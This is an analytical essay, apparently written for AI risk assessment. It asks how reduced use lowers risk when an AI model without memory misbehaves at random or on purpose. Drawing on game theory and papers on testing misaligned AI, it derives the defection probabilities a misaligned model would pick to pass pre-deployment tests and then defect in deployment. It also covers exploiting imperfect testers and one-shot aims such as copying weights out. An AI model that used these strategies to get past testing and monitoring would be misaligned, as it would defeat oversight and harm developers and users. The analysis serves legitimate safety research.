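# When an AI model without memory can only misbehave at random, and what reduced use then buys

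## Random failures, timed failures and the effect of less use

A developer that has doubts about an AI model can use it less, for example by selling access to a few customers instead of the public or by limiting the model to a short list of tasks. Risk assessors then have to estimate how much a given cut in use, such as a tenfold one, reduces the risk of serious misbehaviour. That depends on how the model fails. If it fails at random, a serious failure becomes less likely as use falls. If it misbehaves on purpose and waits for a good moment, the cut may not reduce the risk at all.

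Developers do restrict use of their models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a large jump in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. When Anthropic assessed the risk of serious harm from the model's own misbehaviour, it listed current usage alongside capabilities and propensities. A model with few customers can still be used heavily. Anthropic's own staff relied on this one a great deal for coding, data generation and other work in which it acts with some autonomy.

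### Terms

An *episode*, or use, is one run of the model on one input, from a fresh start to its final output. It may be a single answer or a long programming session. *Exposure*, n, is the number of deployed uses in which misbehaviour could do harm. The *tests* are m episodes, run before deployment, in which the developer would see any misbehaviour and would then not deploy.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) is the source of most of the remaining terms and of the following example. A company plans to run its new coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then use it 10,000 times. In each episode the assistant can *comply*, by writing secure code, or *defect*, by writing code with a security hole. More generally, a model complies when it does what the developer wants and defects when it deliberately takes the harmful action.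 A *misaligned* model has aims that make it prefer defecting, at least when the outcome is real. The words "aims" and "prefer" imply nothing about an inner life. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the system only has to behave as if it reasoned strategically, and they compare it to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until the test ended.

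The *per-use probability*, p, is the chance that the model defects in a given episode. For accidental failures, p is the failure rate, and the arithmetic is the same. A model is *stateless* if it keeps nothing from one episode to the next, so it can use only the current input and its weights, the numbers set by training.

### Failures that strike at random

In one episode the model gets through without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the episodes are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the model gets through all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

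1 − (1 − p)^n

Multiplying out (1 − p)^n gives 1 − np plus terms in p², p³ and so on, which hardly matter when np is small. The chance of at least one failure is then close to np, and it never exceeds np. In this range, risk is nearly proportional to use, so cutting use tenfold cuts risk almost tenfold.

If p = 1/10,000, the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 uses is 63%. If the developer cuts use to 1,000, the chance falls to 9.5%. It falls by a factor of 6.6 rather than 10 because the chance is close to np only when np is small, and here np started at 1. The table shows the effect of the same tenfold cut from other starting points, with p unchanged.

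| Uses before the cut | Expected failures before (np) | Chance of at least one, before | Chance of at least one, after | Chance falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% | 99.995% | 1.0 |

In the bottom rows, at least one failure is nearly certain, so using the model more, or moderately less, barely changes the probability. When np is 10, halving use still leaves a 99.3% chance of at least one failure, though it halves the expected number of failures from ten to five.

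Whether an assessor should focus on the expected number of failures, np, or the chance of at least one failure depends on the harm. If each failure does a bounded amount of damage, such as one insecure module that someone later has to repair, total damage is proportional to np, and halving use halves it. If the first failure is already catastrophic, preventing further failures helps little. The distinction matters for current models. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4, Anthropic claimed strong reassurance against harms that would need long, highly reliable execution while evading detection, and less reassurance against harms that could come from a one-off action. For one-off harms, the assessor should focus on the chance of at least one failure.

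The expected number of failures is np even if failures come in clusters, because the calculation does not assume independence. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a model's failure probability from repeated runs (9,000 outputs per model, over 90 prompts) and multiplies it by the volume of use to get expected incidents. Models with similar scores on a shallow benchmark can differ by an order of magnitude in expected incidents, so the number of incidents avoided by a given cut in use can differ by as much.

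*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability pᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour and computes the chance of at least one such output as 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The simple formula is the special case in which every pᵢ equals p. When the probabilities are small, the chance is roughly their sum, so a tenfold cut in use brings a tenfold cut in risk only if the uses removed are typical of those that remain. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A developer that drops thousands of harmless uses but keeps those few queries therefore reduces the risk very little.

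Jones and colleagues also found that the overall chance of a bad output can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many uses. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so they extrapolate from small sets of queries towards the scale of deployment. In one set of experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the probability of a bad output on the worst query among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it would fail if a model could tell them apart and waited until deployment to misbehave.

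### Failures that wait for their moment

Terrorism risk analysts have faced a version of this problem. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the standard methods, which engineers developed for technical systems, suit hazards that strike at random, such as earthquakes and tornadoes, but not an attacker who gathers information and decides when to act. In one of their examples, an attacker's chance of success varies from day to day, and he waits for a day when it reaches a threshold he has set. A more patient attacker waits longer and succeeds more often. The true risk therefore depends on his decision rule, which the usual formula of threat times vulnerability times consequence omits.

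The best defence also depends on whether the risk comes from chance or from an adversary. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows how to divide a limited budget among sites in each case. The defender should concentrate spending where it has the most impact if the risk is chance, but spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the risk is an adversary. A precaution that works well against chance, such as reduced use, may not work against an adversary.

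Kovařík and colleagues use their coding assistant to contrast random failures with timed ones. In what they call a naïve safety case, a misaligned assistant defects with a fixed probability of 1% on every input. If the assessor starts out at even odds that the assistant is misaligned, 1,000 clean tests bring the odds below 1 in 20,000. (If a misaligned assistant passed anyway, it would write vulnerable code about 100 times in 10,000 uses. Cutting use to 1,000 would reduce that to about ten, and at least one failure would still be almost certain.) They then suppose that the assistant is strategic and knows which inputs are tests. It complies in all 1,000 tests and defects once deployed, so the clean record gives no information about how it will behave in deployment.

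This is a *timed failure*: a defection at a moment the model has chosen. Suppose the model remembers its past episodes and has decided to defect on the first use after testing ends. The chance of a failure is then 100%, whether there are 10,000 deployed uses, 1,000 or ten. Even a simple system can fail this way. In another example that Kovařík and colleagues collect, HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a firmware update. The change was set to take effect only several months later, when detection was less likely. Printing half as many pages would not have prevented the problem.

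Reducing use can stop a model of this sort only by removing the occasions it is waiting for. Suppose the model needs something unusual, such as access to a particular kind of server, and K of the planned uses offer it. If the developer keeps each use with a probability of one in ten, regardless of what it offers, the model is still certain to fail if at least one suitable occasion remains, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^K. That probability is 10% for a single occasion, so the risk falls by as much as use does, but it is 65% for ten occasions and 99.5% for fifty. Against such a model, identifying the dangerous uses helps the developer more than reducing the total number.

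### Why a model call starts from nothing

Timed failures require the model to know where it is in the sequence. The printer has a clock, and the terrorist has a memory and a calendar. A language model, as developers ordinarily serve it, has none of these unless someone supplies them.

Training a language model sets its weights, and running it does not change them, so the ten-thousandth call uses the same weights as the first. Each call applies those weights to a piece of text, called the context, and produces more text. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind a given model name unchanged and to releasing any updated version under a new name, although the machinery around the model, such as the safety classifiers, can change.

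Each request also starts with a fresh context. Kimi, which offers its models to developers through a programming interface, tells customers that if a user gives their age as 27 in one request, the model will not know it in the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says developers must send the whole conversation again with every turn. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because the software around it resends the transcript. Anthropic also lets developers write the model's earlier replies themselves, so a history in the model's context may not be its own.

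Many copies also run at once. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of the character it wants its models to have, lists among Claude's differences from humans that it can lack persistent memory and can run as multiple instances simultaneously. The multiple instances matter as much for timing as the lack of memory does. A thousand copies that start in the same second have no natural order, and unless someone connects them, they cannot agree on which one should act.

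A stateless agent that works for hours on one task can look back over everything still in its context and count the steps. It lacks memory only between episodes, and developers can change that default. OpenAI offers stored conversations that a developer can carry across sessions and devices, Anthropic is testing a short-lived equivalent, and some products add memory of their own.

Where the default holds, a timed strategy is hard to carry out. Only a model that can count to 1,000 across episodes, or recognise the end of testing some other way, can follow the instruction "defect on the first use after 1,000 tests". A stateless copy that sees the same kind of input each time cannot know which use this is, a condition that game theorists call absentmindedness. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives a small example, a game in which two players cooperate over a known number of rounds and each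 punishes the other's defections. Defecting in the last round is tempting because no punishment can follow, but it requires keeping track of the round number. A player without memory can only defect at random, with the same chance each round, and is at least as likely to defect in some earlier round as to defect for the first time in the last. Unless the players discount the future steeply, the attempt loses more than it gains.

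This suggests testing whether statelessness makes a strategic model's failures more like random ones. If the model cannot pick its moment, it has to defect with some probability p on each input. Its deliberate failures are then spread across its uses as accidents would be, and reducing use regains at least part of the benefit it has against random failures. This holds only if the model carries nothing from one episode to another and nothing in the input reveals when to defect. Even then, the model, unlike a faulty machine, can choose p, and it may take the amount of use into account.

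## Why a model without memory has one probability for all like inputs

Game theorists have studied forgetful players since the 1950s, and their work supports a precise but narrower version of the idea that a model without memory has to defect with some fixed probability.

### Situations a player cannot tell apart

Game theorists draw a game as a tree. Each node is a point where someone has to act, each branch is an action, and the payoffs are at the ends. An *information set* is a group of nodes that the player cannot tell apart. A poker player with a given hand, for example, is in the same information set whatever cards the opponent holds. Since the player does not know which node he has reached, he cannot plan different actions for different nodes in the set. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) includes this in its definition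 of a strategy, which assigns one action to each information set, and the player takes that action every time he reaches the set.

The poker player lacks information he never had, whereas a player with *imperfect recall* has forgotten something he once knew or did, so he can no longer tell apart situations with different pasts. A player is *absentminded* if a single run of the game can pass through the same information set more than once. A traveller who forgets whether he locked his front door still knows that he is at the station, so he has imperfect recall but is not absentminded. A patient who cannot tell whether the pill in his hand is today's first or second is absentminded.

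None of this requires a failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver may picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to tell that he is at the seventeenth. They also mention the mathematician John Isbell's 1957 reading, in which the "player" is an organisation whose agents have the same interests, act at different times, and follow common instructions because they cannot communicate well. That is close to the situation of a deployed language model, whose copies all run on the same weights without seeing what the others did. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case as one reason to study such games. Developers test an AI agent in simulation, and it then has to act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the tests.

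In the coding assistant example, with 1,000 tests and 10,000 deployed uses, all the episodes that look alike to the assistant belong to one information set. If every episode looks alike, a full run of testing and deployment passes through that set 11,000 times.

### Drawing a plan once, or drawing at every visit

A player can randomise in two ways. With a *mixed strategy*, he draws a complete plan at random before the game starts and follows it throughout. With a *behavioural strategy*, he sets a probability for each action at each information set and makes a new draw each time he reaches that set.

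Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can produce the same patterns of outcomes whether he draws a whole plan at the start or randomizes at each decision. Suppose he wants to play "left, then left" half the time and "right, then right" the other half. He can draw one of these two plans at the start, or he can toss a coin at the first decision and repeat his move at the second.

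The second method needs memory, because a player who has forgotten his move cannot repeat it. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten her first choice, and she can score only if the two choices match. They would always match if she could draw one plan for both moments, but with two separate fair draws they match half the time. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their analysis because coordinating the two choices would itself amount to a form of memory. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) likewise regard behavioural strategies as the more natural class when players have imperfect recall.

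Absentmindedness also breaks the equivalence in the other direction. A player who draws an action separately on each visit to an information set may act differently from one visit to the next. Drawing a whole plan cannot produce this, because every plan contains only one action for the set.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example shows what such a player gains by choosing at random. A man in a bar plans his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second junction, which gives a payoff of 4. Leaving at the first junction takes him into a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has passed another.

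With a memory, the driver would continue at the first junction, exit at the second, and collect 4. Without one, he has only two fixed plans. "Exit" takes him off at the first junction for a payoff of 0, and "continue" takes him to the motel for a payoff of 1. If he uses a mixed strategy, tossing a coin in the bar to pick one of these plans, his expected payoff is between 0 and 1, so no fixed plan or lottery over fixed plans earns more than 1.

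Now let him draw afresh at each junction and continue with probability c. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability c(1 − c), and he reaches the motel with probability c². His expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²

Tossing a fair coin at each junction (c = 1/2) gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of the payoff curve, 4 − 6c, is zero at c = 2/3, where the expected payoff is highest, at 4/3. With that probability, he exits too early on an average of 3 trips in 9, gets home on 2 and ends up at the motel on 4.

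Randomising helps him because getting home requires different actions at two places he cannot tell apart. More generally, Piccione and Rubinstein prove a result they credit to Isbell, that if a player is never absentminded, then for any behavioural strategy some fixed plan does at least as well. This is because the probability he sets at an information set enters his expected payoff only once along any path, so the payoff is a straight line in that probability and is highest at 0 or 1. With repeated visits, the probability is multiplied by itself, as in c², and the payoff can peak between 0 and 1. Conversely, in any decision problem with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomising strictly better than every fixed plan. The proof puts the whole reward on an outcome that requires two different actions at the same information set.

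A misaligned model that wants to comply in every test and defect in deployment is after an outcome of exactly this kind.

### The paradox at the junction

The driver made his plan in the bar, but a stateless model may work out what to do afresh in every episode. It therefore matters whether a driver who reconsiders on the road reaches the same answer, and Piccione and Rubinstein argue that he may reach a different one.

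The driver who cannot randomise has planned to continue at every junction, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him through both. Exiting would give him 0 at the first or 4 at the second, an expected payoff of 2. Exiting therefore looks better than his plan, although his preferences have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. But if he infers that he would also have exited at any earlier junction, then this must be the first, and he should continue after all.

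A driver who randomises runs into the same problem. With c = 2/3, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so three-fifths of his visits are to the first. If he held fixed his belief that he is at the first junction with probability 3/5, and could reset c for this junction and any later one, he would cut it from 2/3 to 1/3. The only strategy he would not want to change in this way is to exit with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that strategy earns about 1.19, less than the 4/3 of the original plan.

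Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages do differ but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote the two premises of their argument. At a junction the driver can decide only what he does there, and whatever reasoning he follows there he also follows at the other one. So he should take his behaviour at the other junction as given, at c = 2/3, and ask only about the present move:

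- If he exits, he gets 4 in the two-fifths of cases in which this is the second junction, for an expected payoff of 1.6.
- If he continues and this is the first junction, he goes on to the second and expects 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2 there. If this is the second, he gets 1. Weighted by three-fifths and two-fifths, that is again 1.6.

The two options are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann and his co-authors from the same year, restates the conclusion that the optimal decision when the driver plans is also optimal when he acts.

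Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that this is the only correct way to reason. They questioned why a driver who changes his mind at one junction should treat the change as a single event, when he will face identical circumstances at the next. The objection has some force for a language model. Its copies share the same weights, so whatever leads one copy to a decision on a given input will tend to lead the others to the same decision.

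The disagreement comes from two separate choices, a decision rule and a belief rule. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the present act causes, so the driver holds his choice at the other junction fixed, as Aumann and his co-authors do. *Evidential decision theory* treats the present choice as evidence of what he does at every like junction, so he evaluates a whole policy. For his beliefs, the *self-indication assumption* uses frequencies of visits, which gives the three-fifths above. The *self-sampling assumption* keeps the probability that each complete trip had in the bar and divides it equally among that trip's junctions. With c = 2/3, one-third of trips end at the first junction and the rest include both, so his probability of being at the first is 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

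The driver's payoffs give a different answer for different pairings of the two rules:

| Belief rule | Decision rule | Probability of continuing he settles on | Expected payoff, judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | Causal | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Self-indication | Evidential | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Self-sampling | Causal | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Self-sampling | Evidential | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Two of the four pairings agree with the best advance plan in general, not just in the driver's case. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, credit the result for self-indication with causal decision theory to Piccione and Rubinstein, and the result for self-sampling with evidential decision theory to Oesterheld and Conitzer. The second result holds for the driver because self-sampling leaves the probability of every complete trip as it was in the bar, and evidential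 decision theory evaluates the whole policy, so at the junction he again maximises 4c − 3c².

Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet to show how a mismatched pairing can cost money. A player is equally likely to visit an information set once or twice. At each visit someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 in the one-visit case and loses $1 in the two-visit case. Under self-sampling he gives each case probability one half, so a single bet looks worth 5 cents and he accepts. But in the two-visit case he accepts twice and loses $2, so on average he loses 45 cents. He would have refused if he had treated his acceptance as a policy for every visit.

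This dispute affects which probability a stateless model would choose, but not whether it uses a single one, since the driver uses the same probability at both junctions in every row of the table. Chen and colleagues are interested in AI that understands its situation and behaves strategically, so they assume that the systems they study avoid such inconsistencies. Under this assumption, their results hold whether the AI commits to a plan in advance or chooses afresh in each episode using a consistent pair of rules.

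### What statelessness forces on a model

Chen and colleagues apply all this to a developer who runs a number of tests and then decides whether to give the AI one real task. To put every episode into a single information set, the developer has to do two things: run identical copies with identical memories, and make the tests look the same as the real task. The AI's situation is then the driver's, with more junctions. Complying corresponds to continuing, defecting in a test to exiting too early, and defecting on the real task to getting home. (The motel has a worse counterpart. In their model a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed at all than be deployed and comply.)

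With m tests and a per-use probability p, the chance that the AI complies in every test and then defects on the real task is

(1 − p)^m × p

which is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1, and positive everywhere between. If the developer deploys only after a clean record, an AI that always defects never gets deployed, and one that always complies never does what it wanted deployment for. Chen and colleagues conclude that a misaligned AI does better by randomising. They add that agents with imperfect recall are "forced" to randomise independently at each node, because they cannot condition on how their earlier draws came out.

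A model without memory must have the same probability of defecting at every input it cannot tell apart. That probability may be 0 or 1, so it is too strong to say that the model is literally "forced" to randomise. A model whose goals match the developer's complies every time, and a misaligned model that faces no tests and loses nothing by being caught later can defect every time. Only a model whose goals call for something in between, such as complying in the tests and defecting afterwards, has to randomise, because it has no other way to act differently on inputs that look the same to it.

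Itzhak Gilboa's version of the driver's problem shows that having to act the same way each time limits the driver's payoff. It replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom is equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein note that if one agent always exits and the other always continues, their expected payoff is 2. Half the time the exiting agent comes first and they get 0, and half the time it comes second and they get 4. The average of 2 beats the driver's best of 4/3, even though neither agent knows who went first. The plan works because the agents differ. Copies of one model that see the same kind of input can't follow it, because nothing in the input assigns them different roles.

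To defect with an intermediate probability, a model also needs a source of chance. Piccione and Rubinstein object to taking one for granted, and they think the paradox is strongest for a driver who has no coin. Language models usually have one, because the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and the software that runs it draws from them. If the developer sets the software always to take the most probable piece, the same input gives essentially the same output each time, and p for that exact input is close to 0 or 1. The draws must also be separate if deliberate defections are to be independent of one another, as random failures were in the simple formula. If the copies shared one random draw, they could all defect together.

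A model without memory can still have different probabilities of misbehaving on different inputs. In the repeated game in *Algorithmic Rationality*, for example, a player without memory can use tit for tat, a strategy that has done very well in tournaments. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Each player's current input includes that move, so a player without memory can defect with certainty after every defection and cooperate after every cooperation.

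Such a player still cannot save its defection for the last round. If it defects with probability 2% whenever it sees cooperation or starts a 50-round game, its first defection falls in the last round 0.7% of the time and in an earlier round 63% of the time. A player with a counter would defect in the last round every time and score 5 points there instead of 3. But if each round's points are worth 10% less than the previous round's, those 2 extra points are worth only about 0.01 points at the start of the game. Counting is then not worthwhile if using memory takes slightly more than that off the score. In their paper, Halpern and Pass suggest testing the idea on people by showing them how many rounds remain, and they note that competitive swimmers already use lap counters. A visible counter, like a running number in a model's input, would split one information set into fifty and let the player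 choose separately in each.

A model that meets many distinguishable kinds of input therefore has a probability to set for each kind, and the best value of one can depend on the others. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard choosing these probabilities can be. Finding the best strategy under imperfect recall is equivalent to maximising a polynomial in all the probabilities. Even deciding whether a given payoff is achievable is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The paper introduces a set of 61 problems, some of which model the testing of AI agents in simulation. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes did so only on tiny problems. It would be a strong assumption that a model finds the exact optimum in the larger ones. With a single information set the task is far easier, because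 the model has only one number to choose, as the driver did.

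## Which probability a strategic model would choose

When a model has only one probability to set, the best value depends on its goal in deployment and what it risks in the tests. A higher probability of defecting, p, means more defections per use but a smaller chance of being deployed. Kovařík and colleagues published the solution for a model whose goal depends only on how often it defects once deployed. Chen and colleagues published the solution for a model that prefers not being deployed to complying in deployment. The solutions for a model that needs only one success and for a model that faces no tests are unpublished extensions of the same calculation. Most of the numerical examples are also new calculations.

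In all these cases the model cannot tell tests from deployment, and any defection in the tests prevents deployment unless stated otherwise.

### When every deployed defection pays

Take the coding assistant again, with 1,000 tests and 10,000 deployed uses. Suppose that a defection in deployment is worth 1 to it, and that complying in deployment and staying undeployed are both worth 0. It passes the tests with probability (1 − p)^m and then defects np times on average, so it does best by maximising

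(1 − p)^m × np

The slope of this expression is n(1 − p)^(m−1) × [1 − (m + 1)p], which is zero at

p = 1/(m + 1)

The number of uses, n, multiplies the whole expression, so it changes the height of the peak but not its position. With 1,000 tests, the best p is 1/1,001 whether the company plans ten uses or 10,000. Kovařík and colleagues calculate that the assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, introduces about ten security holes over 10,000 uses.

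That is an average of 3.7 holes when we include the cases in which the assistant fails the tests. With half that probability, it would pass 61% of the time but introduce only five holes, for an average of 3.0. With double, it would introduce 20 holes but pass only 14% of the time, for an average of 2.7.

The naïve safety case assumes a known rate of 1%, which a strategic assistant would have no reason to choose. At 1% it would pass the tests about once in 23,000 attempts and introduce an average of 0.004 holes, about 850 times fewer than at its best rate. The assumption also makes a clean record look too reassuring, because it implies that such a record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant chooses its own rate, the probability falls only to 27%.

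Longer testing hardly changes that 27%. The chance of passing m tests is (m/(m + 1))^m, which is 50% for one test and 39% for ten, and never falls below 36.8%. If the developer runs ten times as many tests, the model does best by defecting about a tenth as often, and the two changes almost cancel. But the extra tests reduce the damage after deployment. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, an assistant that passes introduces about one hole per 10,000 uses instead of ten.

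### When the model would rather stay undeployed than comply

Complying with a task might set back a misaligned model's aims, for example if the task is to build tools for detecting misaligned models. Chen and colleagues include this loss in their game. On the one real task, a misaligned AI gets R for defecting, −1 for complying, and 0 if the developer does not deploy it. When R is large, the AI gains much more by defecting than it loses by complying.

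Let c = 1 − p be its chance of complying. The AI maximises

c^m × [R(1 − c) − c]

and the best value is

c = m/(m + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The fraction R/(R + 1) is the break-even point. If the AI complied more often than that, it would lose by being in deployment, so c can't exceed R/(R + 1) however many tests there are. The other fraction keeps c slightly below the break-even point, so that the AI gains something by reaching deployment.

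This is why long testing almost certainly catches such a model. If R = 9, the ceiling is 90%. With ten tests, the AI complies 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing them all. With 100 tests, it complies 89% of the time, but its chance of passing them all is about 1 in 100,000. More tests make it comply more often, but they also give it more chances to defect. Chen and colleagues prove that its chance of passing always falls as the number of tests rises. A model that is indifferent to complying has no such ceiling, so it can keep lowering p as the number of tests rises.

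The developer is sometimes better off deploying a misaligned AI than catching it. In the game, the developer gets G if the deployed AI complies, −1 if it defects, and 0 without deployment. Deploying a misaligned AI is therefore worthwhile if it complies with a probability above 1/(G + 1). The AI accepts any probability of complying below R/(R + 1). These ranges overlap only if R is greater than 1/G.

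Proposition 1 covers a developer that can commit in advance to a number of tests and a rule for deployment. If R is at most 1/G, the best rule is to deploy only AIs that comply in every test. As the number of tests grows, the developer does almost as well as if it knew which AIs were misaligned. Chen and colleagues call this effect *screening*. If R is greater than 1/G, the developer can do better still through *disciplining*. It sets a cutoff just below R/(R + 1) and deploys any AI that complies in at least that share of the tests. A misaligned AI then complies slightly more often than the cutoff, almost always gets deployed, and keeps complying at the same rate because it cannot tell that the tests are over.

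With R = 9 and G = 1, for example, the misaligned AI complies about 90% of the time, and deploying it gives the developer an average payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. More tests do not lower its defection rate of about 10%, so a developer would accept this only if each failure did limited harm. If a failure did a million times as much harm as a success did good, disciplining would be worthwhile only if R exceeded a million.

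Proposition 2 removes the commitment and describes an equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. Where screening is best, it still works with enough tests, because the developer wants to deploy after a clean record but not after a defection. Where disciplining is best, the misaligned AI complies with probability 1/(G + 1), which makes the developer indifferent between deploying it and not. If it complied more often, the developer would always want to deploy, and the AI could defect every time without losing anything. With R = 9 and G = 1, the equilibrium has only two tests, and the AI defects half the time instead of a tenth of the time. Its probability of defecting depends on the developer's payoffs rather than its own. The developer does no better than if it could identify misaligned AIs and deploy only the others.

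Fudenberg and Liang (2025) sum up the two effects in *Friend or Foe* by saying that misaligned types "eventually slip" in testing and behave well to avoid detection. "Slip" fairly describes what a tester sees. The AI meant to defect at some point, but chance determined which test it defected in.

### When the model values being deployed

A model may also get something from complying in deployment. The version of the game in Kovařík and colleagues covers this case with one number, u, the value to the model of a complying use when a defection is worth 1. The best probability is

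p = 1 − m/((m + 1)(1 − u))

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Setting u = 0 gives 1/(m + 1), and setting u = −1/R gives Chen and colleagues' result. The table applies the formula to 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses.

| Value of a complying use (a defection is worth 1) | Best p | Chance of passing the tests | Defections if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 61% | 5 |
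| 0 | 0.0010 | 37% | 10 |
| −0.001 | 0.0020 | 14% | 20 |
| −0.01 | 0.011 | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| −1 | 0.50 | practically 0 | 5,005 |

If complying is worth even a thousandth as much as defecting, the model never defects. A model that always complies gets u from every deployed use. If it instead defects with a small probability p, it gains p(1 − u) per use from the defections, but it fails the tests with probability about mp, which reduces its payoff by mpu per use. The loss is at least as large as the gain whenever u is at least 1/(m + 1).

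Chen and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix. If complying on the real task is worth at least half as much to the AI as defecting, a single test is enough to make it comply every time. An AI could plausibly have such preferences. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists wanting to be deployed regardless of reward among the motivations training might produce, though Redwood describes the post as speculation.

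The estimate of ten security holes is therefore fragile. It assumes the model is exactly indifferent between complying and staying undeployed. If that preference shifts in either direction by one thousandth of the value of a defection, the estimate changes to zero or twenty. Nobody can measure a model's preferences that precisely, so the formula is more useful for showing whether p rises or falls than for predicting its value.

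### When one success is enough

A model can achieve some aims with one defection. For example, it gains little from copying its weights to an outside server a second time. The same calculation applies if the developer would withdraw the model after its first defection.

Such a model maximises the chance of passing the tests and then defecting at least once:

(1 − p)^m × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

Write q for 1 − p. The expression becomes q^m − q^(m+n), and its slope is zero where m = (m + n)q^n. The best p therefore satisfies

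(1 − p)^n = m/(m + n)

Here the best choice of p depends on n, the number of uses the model expects. With 1,000 tests, p is about 0.00024 if the model expects 10,000 uses, 0.00069 if it expects 1,000, and 0.00095 if it expects 100. With a single use, p is 1/(m + 1), as it was for the model that profits from every defection, because the two aims are then the same. A model that expects many uses can choose a low p because it will probably still defect in at least one of them, while a model that expects few has to take more risk in the tests.

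A model that needs only one success is harder to catch than one that profits from every defection. If it will be used 10,000 times after testing, it passes the tests 79% of the time, compared with 37% for the other model, and then defects 2.4 times on average, compared with ten. It is therefore less worrying when each defection does minor harm, but more dangerous when a single defection is catastrophic, because it is more likely to reach deployment and then defect at least once.

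### When there are no tests

If the developer deploys without testing, the factor (1 − p)^m disappears. A model that gains from every defection then maximises np by setting p = 1. A model that needs at least one success also does best with p = 1, since extra defections carry no penalty. Neither model has a reason to randomise, even though both still lack memory.

The answer changes if the model wants exactly one defection, perhaps because a second would expose the first. The chance of exactly one in n uses is

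np(1 − p)^(n−1)

which is highest at p = 1/n. Over 10,000 uses the model then gets its single defection 37% of the time, none at all another 37% of the time, and two or more the remaining 26%. A model that remembered its past uses could defect once, stop, and succeed every time.

Forgetting makes the probability of misbehaving, p, the same for every use the model cannot tell apart, but does not make it low. A low p therefore comes from a threat of detection or a penalty for repetition.

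The threat also has to take away something the model wants. Suppose there are no tests, but monitors notice one in ten of the model's deployed defections, and the developer withdraws it as soon as they do. If the model defects every time, it averages ten defections before withdrawal. If it defects 1% of the time and has 10,000 uses, it averages almost as many, only later. Monitoring limits the damage, but it gives a model that cares only about defections no reason to hold back. Tests do give it a reason, because it gains nothing by defecting in a test and doing so can take away every later opportunity.

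### If testers miss some defections

Suppose testers notice a defection only with probability s. The model then passes with probability (1 − sp)^m. The calculation is the same as before with sp in place of p, so for a model that profits from every defection the best choice is

p = 1/(s(m + 1))

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. If testers notice one defection in ten, the coding assistant defects about 1% of the time, passes with the same 37% probability, and introduces about 100 holes instead of ten. An assessor who looked only at how often misaligned models fail the tests would see no sign that testers were missing nine defections in ten.

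A defection can go unreported even when a reviewer notices it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an audit by multiplying the probabilities that a reviewer catches a fault, has adequate evidence for it and then reports it. It assumes, without measurements, that auditors report 60%, 90% or all of the faults they catch, depending on their grade, and that an audit deserves no credit if the reviewer and the reviewed are the same. If reviewers caught half of all defections, always had enough evidence and reported 60% of what they caught, s would be 30%. The assistant would then defect about once in 300 uses and introduce 33 holes.

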